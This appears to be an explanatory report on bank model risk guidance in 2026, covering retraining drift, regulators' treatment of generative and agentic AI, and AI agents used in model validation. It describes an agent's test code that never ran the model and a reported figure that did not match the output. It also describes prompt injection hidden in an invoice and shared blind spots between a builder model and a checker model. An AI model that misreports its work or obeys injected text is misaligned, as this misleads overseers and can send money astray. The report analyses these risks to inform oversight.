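| The approved inputs, with settings inside tested ranges | A new input or type of model |
| AUC of at least 0.88 on the latest month with known outcomes | A lower AUC |
| Up to 2% more honest payments blocked than under last week's version | A larger increase |
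| Card payments | Any other use |

If a new version fails, the bank keeps last week's version and someone investigates. The validators replay the past year to see how often the limits would have stopped a version and whether those versions were bad. If the replay takes 400 hours, checking the records takes two hours a week, and four versions a year need 40 hours each, the first year takes 664 hours in total.

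The bank also has to control repeated attempts to pass its tests. Retraining usually involves some randomness, so a developer whose new version fails can retrain the model and get a different result. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance that at least one will pass. The procedure should record every attempt and limit how many are allowed.

Fraud reports arrive late. If most customers report a stolen card within six weeks, a bank that retrains its fraud model every Sunday can't properly measure a version's performance until it has released six newer ones. In the meantime, it can monitor the share of payments blocked, customer complaints and the population stability index.

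### How small permitted changes add up

The limit on blocked payments compares each version with the one before. Suppose the first version blocks 5,000 of every million honest payments, and each of the next 51 blocks 2% more than its predecessor:

5,000 × 1.02^51 ≈ 13,700

By the end of the year the bank blocks almost three times as many honest payments, although every version passed.

If the changes were random in direction, they would mostly cancel out. Independent weekly changes of 1% in either direction would typically add up to about 7% after 51 retrainings, but a 1% increase each time would compound to 66%. A fraud model can easily drift in one direction because its own decisions affect the data used to train the next version. If the bank records a blocked payment as fraud unless the customer complains, some honest payments will be mislabelled as fraud, and the next version will learn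 to block more payments like them.

A bank can catch small changes that add up over many retrainings by comparing every version of a model with the first validated one as well as with last week's. If each retraining adds 2% and the bank allows a total increase of 10%, the fifth retraining goes back to the validators, because 1.02^5 is 1.104. The versions being compared should score the same recent payments, so that a change in customers isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

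The comparison between the first and latest versions also needs a fixed minimum. After a year, the first version might have an AUC of 0.80 on new payments and the latest 0.85. The latest version is better than the first but still below the minimum of 0.88. Fraud may have become harder to detect, with retraining making up for only part of the decline in performance.

A fraud model has to change as thieves change their methods, so exceeding the 10% limit doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The validators may decide that the new behavior is right and make the latest version the new baseline. If they do this every quarter without much thought, four increases of 10% can leave the bank blocking 46% more legitimate payments by the end of the year.

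Uddin suggests another comparison that needs no fraud reports, also made with the original. Each month the bank ranks the inputs by their attributions and calculates the correlation with the original ranking. A correlation below 0.80 would signal that the model now detects fraud differently. Uddin expects this warning to come weeks before the AUC falls, but illustrates it only with a fictional bank. Correlated inputs can also swap places in the ranking even when the model's decisions have hardly changed.

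Slow drift also makes recovery harder. If a model fails suddenly, the bank can return to last week's version, but after a year of drift, last week's version has nearly the same fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggested that banks approve fallback models in advance. It also said six months between monitoring reports might be too long for a model that can recalibrate itself. A model that recalibrates weekly would go through 26 versions in that time.

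### Britain's SS1/23 and Canada's E-23

The British and Canadian supervisors address retraining more directly than the US agencies do. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since 17 May 2024, covers UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026), an amendment of 23 April 2026 clarified that firms do not have to meet the expectations in *SS1/23* to get that permission. Firms have 12 months to comply after they first receive permission.

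Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final guideline on model risk management, E-23, on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management*. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions had told OSFI that the 12-month transition it first proposed was too short and had asked for three years. Until May 2027, an older version that covers only deposit-taking institutions applies, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. The new version will also cover insurers and other federally regulated institutions.

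OSFI's *Guideline E-23* and SS1/23 differ in how they treat a model that changes:

| | SS1/23 | E-23 from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Covered, including models with qualitative output | Named in the definition of a model |
| What prompts new work | Material changes, including those that build up over time | Any modification, including a change to parameters |
| How to check a change | Compare outputs before and after it with actual outcomes | Review in proportion to the model's risk rating |
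| Automatic recalibration | Included in the definition of dynamic models | Needs its own monitoring process |
| Explainability | Can raise a model's complexity rating | Requirements vary with purpose, autonomy and effect on customers |

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) directly addresses the problem of the drifting fraud model. The regulator's draft had a separate expectation for models that recalibrate themselves. Some firms objected that recalculating every performance test automatically would take too much computing power and might be impractical for trading and pricing models. The regulator merged this expectation with the one on model changes, but it still expects firms to manage the risk that a series of small recalibrations adds up to a material, untested change.

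In E-23, OSFI ties the extent and frequency of reviews to a model's risk and asks institutions to define which modifications are material. A bank could therefore argue that an automatic check against approved limits is a proportionate review of an ordinary weekly version of the fraud model, although E-23, read literally, would require a review every week because each retraining changes the model's parameters. E-23 asks for a process to handle model drift but doesn't mention the accumulation of small changes. A Canadian bank that defines materiality only by comparison with the previous week's version could therefore miss the problem that the British text describes.

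Neither text sets a numerical limit on how much a model may change. The Prudential Regulation Authority found in 2025 that firms often tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's tier but mostly set no quantitative limits in their policies. It also found that some firms listed some machine-learning models as low complexity in their inventories, even though their policies required at least a medium rating. At such a firm, a fraud model that changes every week could be placed in a tier that validators check only every few years.

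The US agencies say less, and do not explain how a bank could approve retraining in advance. The OCC's 2021 handbook gave national bank examiners more detailed material and also discussed AI and explainability, but the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) rescinded it. A US bank that retrains a fraud model weekly now has to decide for itself how much the model may differ from the version its validators first approved.

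## Generative and agentic AI outside the 2026 guidance

The 2026 guidance covers a bank's fraud model, even one that changes every week, but not a language model that the bank uses to answer customers whose payments were blocked. Language models, which produce text in response to text, are a form of generative AI. Agentic AI also takes actions, such as looking up an account and sending a refund, with some freedom to choose its next step.

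### What the agencies left out

When the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models in April 2026, the one reason they gave was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote, quoted in the vendor blog post *SR 26-2 lands* from Roval AI, adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* concludes that banks have to fill the gap themselves.

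In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association urged the government to clarify how existing guidance on model risk and outside suppliers applied to AI (CBA, 2025). The 2026 guidance instead excluded generative AI, leaving open what banks should do about it.

A single decision can also depend on both a model that the guidance covers and one that it doesn't. Suppose the bank uses a language model to count missed payments in the rent records of loan applicants with no payment history, then feeds the count into the scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. If the language model outputs "zero" whenever it can't read a page, the bank has recreated the false zeros that its validator found in the payment file. A validator who checks the scorecard's inputs might catch this, but the agencies offer no advice on how to test the language model.

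The agencies promised to ask the industry for information "in the near future". According to the OCC, the request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, so its questions are unknown. A 2021 request asked how financial institutions used AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they had, according to the OECD's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of AI* (2025). Banks answered it before ChatGPT existed, so their answers are of little help with today's language models.

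### Laws, contracts and examiners

The exclusion doesn't exempt these systems from the law. A US bank that refuses someone credit must be able to give the main reasons, whatever software it used. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how the bank reached its decision, and the bank is responsible if the explanation is false. Stanley (2026) argues more generally in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still confront the risks even if regulators find definitive guidance impractical.

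A bank that uses a vendor's language model can also look to the agencies' guidance on third parties, though they are revising that too. They asked for comments on a proposed version in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Meanwhile, much depends on the bank's contract with the vendor. A large bank might get 60 days' notice of any change to the model and access to the old version until it has tested the new one, while a small bank may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

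By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI's risks, citing six people familiar with the matter. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

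Examiners can ask questions more easily than they can act on the answers. In August the OCC and FDIC adopted standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. If a bank's AI refund agent keeps no record of why it sent each refund, that is a documentation problem, and an examiner might have trouble criticizing the bank for it until the wrong refunds add up to a serious loss.

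### Why a language model is hard to validate

A scorecard has one purpose, and its validator tests it for that purpose. A bank might use one language model to summarize phone calls, draft emails, read contracts and sort complaints. Xiao (2026) reported in *The do-it-all machine* that banks were racing to understand the risks of such systems. If 40 departments use the same model, the bank could register it once, but the entry would then have no single purpose to test. If the bank instead registers 40 uses, giving each the 40 hours of a Tier 3 validation would take 1,600 hours, more than one validator can work in a year.

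Many of these uses also have no later event to compare with the output. A default prediction can be checked against whether the borrower defaults, but someone has to read a complaint to judge whether a summary of it is accurate. If reviewers read 300 summaries and find serious mistakes in six, the error rate in the sample is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. Reviewers may also disagree about which mistakes are serious.

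Nor does a language model always give the same answer to the same question. It builds its text by repeatedly drawing the next word or part of a word from a probability distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, therefore propose testing the whole range of answers. The validator puts the same question to the model many times, each time in a fresh session, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The validator then changes the question and measures how far the shares move. The usual measure is the total variation distance,

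½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

where *p* is an answer's share before the change, *q* is its share afterward, and the sum covers all the answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two sets of answers have nothing in common.

Borrower classification is one of the two tasks on which the researchers try their method. As an invented example, a validator asks a language model 200 times how risky a loan applicant is, then adds one sentence that mentions the applicant's divorce:

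| Answer | Original file | With the divorce mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Medium risk | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| High risk | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

The distance is 0.15, while chance alone would typically produce about 0.04 with samples of this size. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that such a shift does not by itself prove discrimination, since personal information can sometimes predict a relevant outcome. That argument would be a poor defense in US lending, because the law forbids lenders from treating applicants worse for being divorced.

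The method needs only the model's answers, so a bank can use it on a vendor's model whose workings are secret. But it can miss rare answers. If the model gives a disastrous answer once in 200 runs on average, 200 runs have a 37% chance of including none. The method also covers only the wordings the validator thinks of. A test with 500 applicants, 20 wordings and 200 runs of each combination takes two million runs, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed cent per run. Developers can turn off most of the randomness, which would reduce the number of runs needed, but a slightly different wording could still produce a different answer.

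Test results hold only for the version tested, and a vendor can change its model without telling the bank. The monthly check that exposes a change in a purchased credit score works less well for a language model, because its answers vary from month to month even when the vendor has changed nothing. The bank has to compare the proportions of different answers instead, and it will miss small changes because they look like normal variation.

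Agents add the risk that one mistake leads to another. If an agent needs 20 steps to settle a disputed payment and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes without a mistake only 82% of the time. A validator who tests each step separately would see a 1% error rate. Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than a bad estimate, because the agent may already have sent the money.

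### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. An executive order published in October had renamed AI "super intelligence", and the OCC uses the term for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term therefore covers even an ordinary customer-service chatbot, whereas in AI research it usually means a system far more capable than people.

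The framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, because the OCC considers the April guidance applicable to other AI models. It has 16 components, grouped into six pillars. Here they are with an invented agent that pays suppliers' invoices:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Pay approved suppliers, but never add a new one |
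| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unsuitable | A wrong payment may be impossible to recover |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorized or unsafe actions | A person approves payments above $10,000 |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The head of accounts, with a named deputy |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Staff can stop the agent and pay by hand |
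| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Monthly tests with false invoices |

When assessing control, examiners consider two kinds of human supervision. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a human "in the loop" as someone who approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank can have either kind in its policies but not in practice. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and one employee has to approve them all in eight hours, each gets about 14 seconds. If the employee only monitors the payments, and they leave the bank within five seconds, the employee has no practical ability to intervene.

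According to Morrison Foerster, the framework treats some model risk management principles as potentially instructive for AI, including in validation and monitoring. How often and how independently a bank does this work can vary with the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, how random its output is and how much the bank relies on a vendor. Monitoring can also cover rare events that could do serious harm, which an average error rate would hide.

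The OCC does not ask banks to add up their AI risk across systems. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, since its failures show up as credit losses, legal violations or operational problems. That is sensible for a single system, but less so when many uses share a vendor. If 40 departments use one vendor's language model, a bad update can affect all of them at once, and reviewing each use separately may not show how much the bank depends on that vendor. Morrison Foerster lists concentrations among the items a bank's internal reports might include.

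### Tiers based on what a system can do

The OCC suggests that banks may classify AI uses by their potential consequences, by how much agency the bank transfers to the system and by the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the AI. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. With some invented details, the comparison looks like this:

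| | Payment agent | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A few fixed rules | A large language model |
| Consequence of an error | Money leaves the bank | An employee has to fix a sentence |
| Agency transferred | Starts payments itself | Suggests text |
| Human oversight | Someone checks a daily report | An employee reads every draft |

This differs from the usual way of tiering models, which counts complexity toward inherent risk. Complexity is of little use for ranking language models because all of them would get the highest score. The OCC's approach also covers the payment agent. The April guidance excludes agents, and even if it covered them, this one would probably not count as a model because its fixed rules may have no statistical or economic theory behind them.

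How likely a system is to go wrong still matters. Suppose two agents can pay invoices with the same limits and supervision. One matches invoice numbers by a fixed rule, and the other is a language model that reads the whole invoice. A thief could hide an instruction in the invoice's text, such as to send the money to another account, and only the language model might follow it. The OCC's three main criteria would put both agents in the same tier, but examiners can still distinguish them because the longer list of factors Morrison Foerster gives also includes explainability, the scope of the system's permissions and its links to other systems.

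### No expectations for banks

The OCC states that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks. Banks do not have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC also words it cautiously, writing that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow, where the 2011 guidance would have used "should".

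Banks will probably read the framework closely, as they did the 2011 guidance. Morrison Foerster tells its clients that it gives insight into what examiners may consider. If a bank knows that an examiner may ask who can stop its AI payment agent, it has a reason to find out beforehand. Unlike the 2011 guidance, the framework is a text the OCC intends to revise regularly, so banks may be less inclined to build permanent departments around it.

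The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Two banks that rent the same language model could therefore face different questions about it.

### Committees, logs and human review

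Most of the banks in Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* had set up AI governance committees alongside their model risk departments and split responsibility between several groups. A separate committee makes sense because a customer-service chatbot raises questions about privacy, security and consumer law that a specialist in default models may not be able to answer.

Splitting responsibility makes it easier to miss faults where two systems meet. In the rent-record example, the AI committee might approve the language model because it reads 97% of pages correctly, and the scorecard's validator might accept the committee's approval. Neither would have checked whether the other 3% of pages turn into zeros. The bank also needs to settle who can shut down the language model if the two groups disagree.

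A third of the banks in the study keep no logs for their generative AI models, and few systematically review the prompts that staff and customers enter. Logs matter more for these systems than for a scorecard. If a customer disputes a refusal, the bank can put the same inputs into the scorecard and get the same result. A language model might give a different answer the second time, so the bank needs a record of the question, the answer and the model version. However, a log of every conversation will contain customers' private information. The larger banks concentrate their reviews on higher-risk uses, which is a reasonable compromise if they have classified the uses correctly.

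Few of the banks formally evaluate whether human review works. Some global systemically important banks and newer challenger banks use tools to test it, while others rely on judgment. This is the most worrying finding, because human review is often the main reason for considering a system safe. Suppose the invoice agent gets 2% of its 2,000 daily payments wrong, and the bank assumes that its reviewers catch all 40. To test this, the bank slips 100 false invoices into their work over several weeks, and they catch 60. If they catch the same share of real mistakes, the bank sends 16 wrong payments every day.

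The test takes few resources, but it can make reviewers look better than they are if they know about it. The study's percentages are also rough, because a third of its 44 banks is about 15, and banks that take part in a study of model risk may be better organized than the rest.

### Premature rules or missing guidance

The case for the exclusion rests partly on what happened after 2011, when small banks treated guidance as rules and revalidated simple models every year. Detailed advice on testing the language models of early 2026 might have become outdated faster, and a bank could have ended up documenting tests for a model its vendor had already withdrawn. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) describes the exclusion as an opening for the industry to contribute through the promised request for information, "not a retreat". That argument has weakened with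 each month that passed without a request.

Critics object that the agencies have said the least about the systems banks understand least. American Banker complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. It cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That is weak evidence, because the figure is not limited to banks and may reflect a small starting number. A rise from 9 lawsuits to 97 would also be 978%. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies.

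The excluded systems differ in risk. Because the exclusion depends on the type of technology, it covers both a tool that drafts internal emails, which can do little harm, and an agent that moves customers' money. The OCC itself argued in November that technology is a poor basis for judging risk.

The speed of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to exclude these systems from the general principles, such as keeping a list of them, limiting their use and having someone independent challenge them. These principles don't depend on how a language model works, and the agencies had already written that nothing in the guidance was enforceable. The OCC then produced a framework for the same technology within seven months, with regular updates planned to keep up with changes.

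Defenders of the exclusion could argue that banks would have treated even general principles as rules, and that some might have fully validated every chatbot. The agencies could have reduced that risk by saying, as they did for immaterial models, that low-risk uses need little more than identification and monitoring.

The exclusion also affects a validator who wants to delay the refund agent until someone has tested its human review. The validator has even less to cite than in a dispute over a scorecard, because neither the April guidance nor the November framework helps. The validator therefore has to rely on the bank's own AI policy, which another committee may have written.

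## Using automated tests and AI agents to validate models

Some banks also use AI for validation work. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) points out in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that the April guidance covers the scorecard under review but not a language model that helps to review it. Much of the automation in banks is simpler and needs no AI.

### From test scripts to automated approval

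A bank can automate validation in steps, each leaving less for a person to do. For the loan scorecard, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test suite | Runs the back-test and sensitivity tests on every version | Chooses the tests and interprets the results |
| Automatic monitoring | Calculates the population stability index every month and sends an alert above 0.1 | Decides what to do about an alert |
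| Generated documents | Fills in the validation report's tables and standard text | Checks the report and writes the conclusions |
| AI agent that drafts findings | Reads the developers' file and proposes a finding about the false zeros | Decides whether the finding is right and how serious it is |
| Automated approval | Puts a version into use if it passes | Sets the rules in advance |

A standard test suite could have shown the scorecard's validator that the third risk band had 139 defaults instead of the predicted 84. It would have linked the error to borrowers with no payment history only if somebody had programmed it to split the loans by whether borrowers had a payment history.

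Retraining a fraud model every week within approved limits is already a narrow form of automated approval. The decision does not involve a language model, and anyone with the data can recalculate the result.

Most banks still have limited automation in model validation. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 44% of banks had automated statistical tests, 26% data preparation and 14% report writing. More than half expected to automate more of each.

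The benefits so far are modest. In the same survey, 26% of banks said automation had significantly improved the efficiency of validation, while 36% saw no effect. For accuracy, 21% reported a significant improvement and 48% saw no effect. But 18% of banks had automated nothing, so some of those reporting no effect may have had little automation to judge.

McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, is more optimistic. It estimates that validation time could fall by 30% to 50%, and by more with AI agents, but does not explain where the range comes from. At the invented bank with 3,000 models, a 30% to 50% cut would free 32 to 53 of the 105 validators. If the inventory grew by 20% a year, the added work would use up even the larger saving in less than four years.

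Banks also use language models to grade the output of other language models, a method called LLM-as-judge. Almost a third of the banks in Risk.net's 2026 study have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, but few use a language-model judge to support autonomous sign-off. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) supports this restraint, arguing that metrics, human reviewers and language-model judges each give incomplete evidence, and that in finance a judge should be "controlled, auditable, and subordinate to the validation objective".

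### Agent teams that build and review models

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025), Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan of the card company Discover Financial Services describe building one team of AI agents to develop models and another to review them. Each agent is a language model with a role and a task, and most can run code. A human expert chooses which agent works next, gives it instructions and corrects its mistakes.

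The development team splits the data, looks for gaps and outliers, prepares the inputs, chooses a type of model and its settings, and trains and tests the model. In the review team, one agent compares the developers' documents with a modeling guide, and another refits the model with the same settings. A third examines which inputs matter most, and a fourth tests the model on altered data. Each team also has one agent that writes documentation and another, the "judge", that assesses the other agents' work for the human expert.

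The researchers tried the teams on three public data sets. They compared the development team's models with those from AutoML, software that searches for a good model without using a language model, and with a popular solution on Kaggle, a website where data scientists share their work. On card fraud, the agents' model caught 81.6% of frauds and AutoML's caught 70.4%, with similar precision. On loan defaults, the agents' model was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for AutoML and 93.7% for the Kaggle solution.

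The evidence on the review team is much weaker. The researchers did not plant errors for it to find or compare it with human validators or ordinary test scripts. When an agent randomly altered the loan model's inputs, the share of predicted defaults that were real fell from 97.2% to 52.2%. That is a useful warning about the model, but a short script could have run the same test.

On the third data set, which covered credit card approval, the model scored about 99.9%, and its most important inputs included whether applicants owned a work phone or a mobile phone. Phone ownership should not predict repayment almost perfectly, so an experienced validator would suspect that information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs. Okpala and colleagues instead took the model's stable performance on altered data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

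The published log of the loan default review also shows how much the agents depended on the human expert. The agent that refitted the model wrote code that failed, and the expert told it which software library to load. The agent assigned to test the model on altered data returned no results. The expert read its code and found that it never ran the model on that data.

In the log, the software's output gives an AUC of 0.77 for the randomly altered data, but the agent's final answer gives 0.82, which is the output's figure for the extreme inputs. The researchers write that they checked every output by hand, so either they missed this discrepancy or it arose when they prepared the log for publication.

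### Giving an agent credit only for new faults

Ahmadi Achachlouei criticizes the lack of a comparison between AI agents and ordinary test scripts and proposes a way to make one. A bank that introduces agents usually also organizes its records and standardizes its tests. If it then finds more faults than it did by hand, the improvement may come from those changes rather than the agents.

The proposal therefore compares three arrangements. P0 is the bank's current, mostly manual practice. P1 is a deterministic workflow, a fixed sequence of tests and record checks that gives the same result every time and uses no language model. P2 is the same workflow plus one task for an AI agent. Comparing P1 with P0 measures the value of the workflow, and comparing P2 with P1 measures the value of the agent.

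The agent may propose findings and further tests, but it can't skip a required test, decide how serious a finding is or approve a model. If the bank switches the agent off, the workflow continues as before. The agent must also treat the developers' documents as evidence and never as instructions, because a document could contain text designed to manipulate it.

The bank credits an agent with detecting a fault only if the workflow had not already reported it. If the agent saves time by explaining a known fault, the bank counts that as hours saved. If the agent finds something that a fixed test could have caught, the bank credits the discovery once and adds the test to the workflow before the next round, so that it doesn't keep paying to run an agent for work that a few lines of code can do.

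To test this scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei made six versions of an invented scorecard with five faults in total. The workflow reported three of them: a wrong weight that turns a refusal into an approval, an error at the boundary between two groups of applicants, and a missing test of that boundary.

The workflow misses the other two faults. In one, the developer called the model's calibration acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults and the model had predicted 20. In the other, a study of applicants by district lacks the figures needed to see how the model affects different groups. Two of the six versions have no faults, but one of them has harmless differences that a careless reviewer might report as faults.

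Five simple scripts then played the part of the agent:

| Script | Cases judged correctly | All faults found | Faults found beyond the workflow | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reviewer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the workflow's report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | False alarms on 9 of 14 harmless items |
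| Adopts the developer's statements | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

The usual scores in the second and third columns are the same for all four flawed scripts. By those scores, a script that only copies the workflow's report has found 60% of the faults, although it has detected nothing new. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added to the workflow a test for the group with 45 defaults, the copying script's scores rose to 5 of 6 and 4 of 5 without any change to the script.

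Ahmadi Achachlouei's experiment, which used versions of a single scorecard, shows that the scoring method can distinguish five behaviors its designer chose in advance. Ahmadi Achachlouei has not evaluated a real AI agent, but a planned pilot would give one 24 cases, two from each of 12 families of related cases. Two validators would score its work without knowing which arrangement had produced it. The pilot would fail if, for example, fewer than 20 of the 24 outputs were complete.

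The first step of automation can also go wrong, as the development of the test software showed. One early version passed all 41 of its own checks, even though the part that compared the scorecard with a reference calculation never ran the scorecard and so always passed. In an earlier version, the scorecard and the reference calculation used the same code, so they would have produced the same errors. Ahmadi Achachlouei found these two defects and seven others in AI-assisted reviews. A bank can look for such defects by deliberately breaking a model and checking whether the tests fail.

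### How many trials and how many hours

A bank that tries an agent on 12 cases and sees no serious failure has learned less than it may think. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that the bank can't rule out with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

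If an agent completes 12 independent cases without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 22%. To bring the bound down to 1%, the bank needs 299 cases without a failure. The 24 cases in the planned pilot count as 12 here because they come in families of two, and an agent that fails on one member of a family will probably fail on the other.

A bank that used the agent for 20 reviews a year would need 15 years to complete 299, and the agent's language model would change many times in that period. To finish sooner, the bank would have to use invented cases, which are informative only if they resemble its real models. Ahmadi Achachlouei would rely on software permissions to prevent actions that must never happen, such as an agent approving a model, and would test those permissions by trying to break them, because a long record without such an action can't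 show that the agent is unable to take it.

The second formula gives the number of staff hours an agent must save per review to pay for itself:

*h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

*C* is the extra fixed cost of the agent, *N* is the number of reviews over which the bank spreads that cost, *c* is the extra cost per review apart from staff time, and *r* is the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, 20 reviews, $100 per review and $150 an hour, the result is

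($100,000/20 + $100) / $150 = 34 hours

With 10 reviews it is about 67 hours, and with 50 it is 14.

These savings are net of the time validators spend checking and rewriting the agent's drafts and the time developers spend answering unnecessary questions. Ahmadi Achachlouei also wants the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the saving to exceed *h*. An average saving of 40 hours, with an interval from 30 to 50, would not be enough if the break-even point were 34.

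If the invented bank used an agent for only 20 reviews, the agent would need to save 34 hours on each to break even. That is 8.5% of a 400-hour Tier 1 validation but 85% of a 40-hour Tier 3 validation, so the agent could break even on Tier 1 models but hardly on Tier 3 models. If the bank used the same agent for 500 Tier 3 models, the agent would need to save only two hours on each. That saving is easier to achieve, but the agent would then do most of its work on the models that validators examine least closely.

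### When the builder and the checker share blind spots

Okpala and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for both the team of agents that trained models and the team that replicated and tested them. The judges in both teams ran on DeepSeek-R1. If a language model writes code that treats a blank payment history as a clean one, a checker that runs on the same language model may make the same mistake and accept the code.

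Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

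Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the danger as a formula. If two models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false statement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If a builder and a checker each accepted 20% of false statements and their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. At those correlations, both would accept 9.8% of false statements if they came from the same family and 8.2% if they came from different families. Halving both models' error rates would help much more than using different families, lowering the share to 4.2% within the same family.

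The researchers' measurements fit this pattern. Choosing models from different families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements under one of their two methods of reading a model's internal activity, and did not reduce them under the other. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that a typical pair jointly accepted were false. That figure comes from a test in which half of the statements were false and the 15 models, some of them small, had to answer without reasoning first. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

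Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A bank could ask both models whether the payment file records missing histories as zeros, and separately whether it does not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. If the file does record them as zeros but both models answer no to the first question and yes to the second, the check misses the errors because each model's answers are consistent.

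Experiments with AI reviewers suggest that a reviewer's ability may matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Anthropic's Claude. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the same model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from a better reviewer. Some records of the same-model reviews lack the original output, so they cannot be verified.

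Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 tasks and review their own and each other's work. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests:

| Author | No review | Review by Claude | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

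A different but weaker model made Claude's programs worse when it reviewed them. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs, so reviewing with the same model can help. However, the reviewers could not run the programs, and their corrected versions automatically replaced the originals. A bank's developers could normally reject a bad correction.

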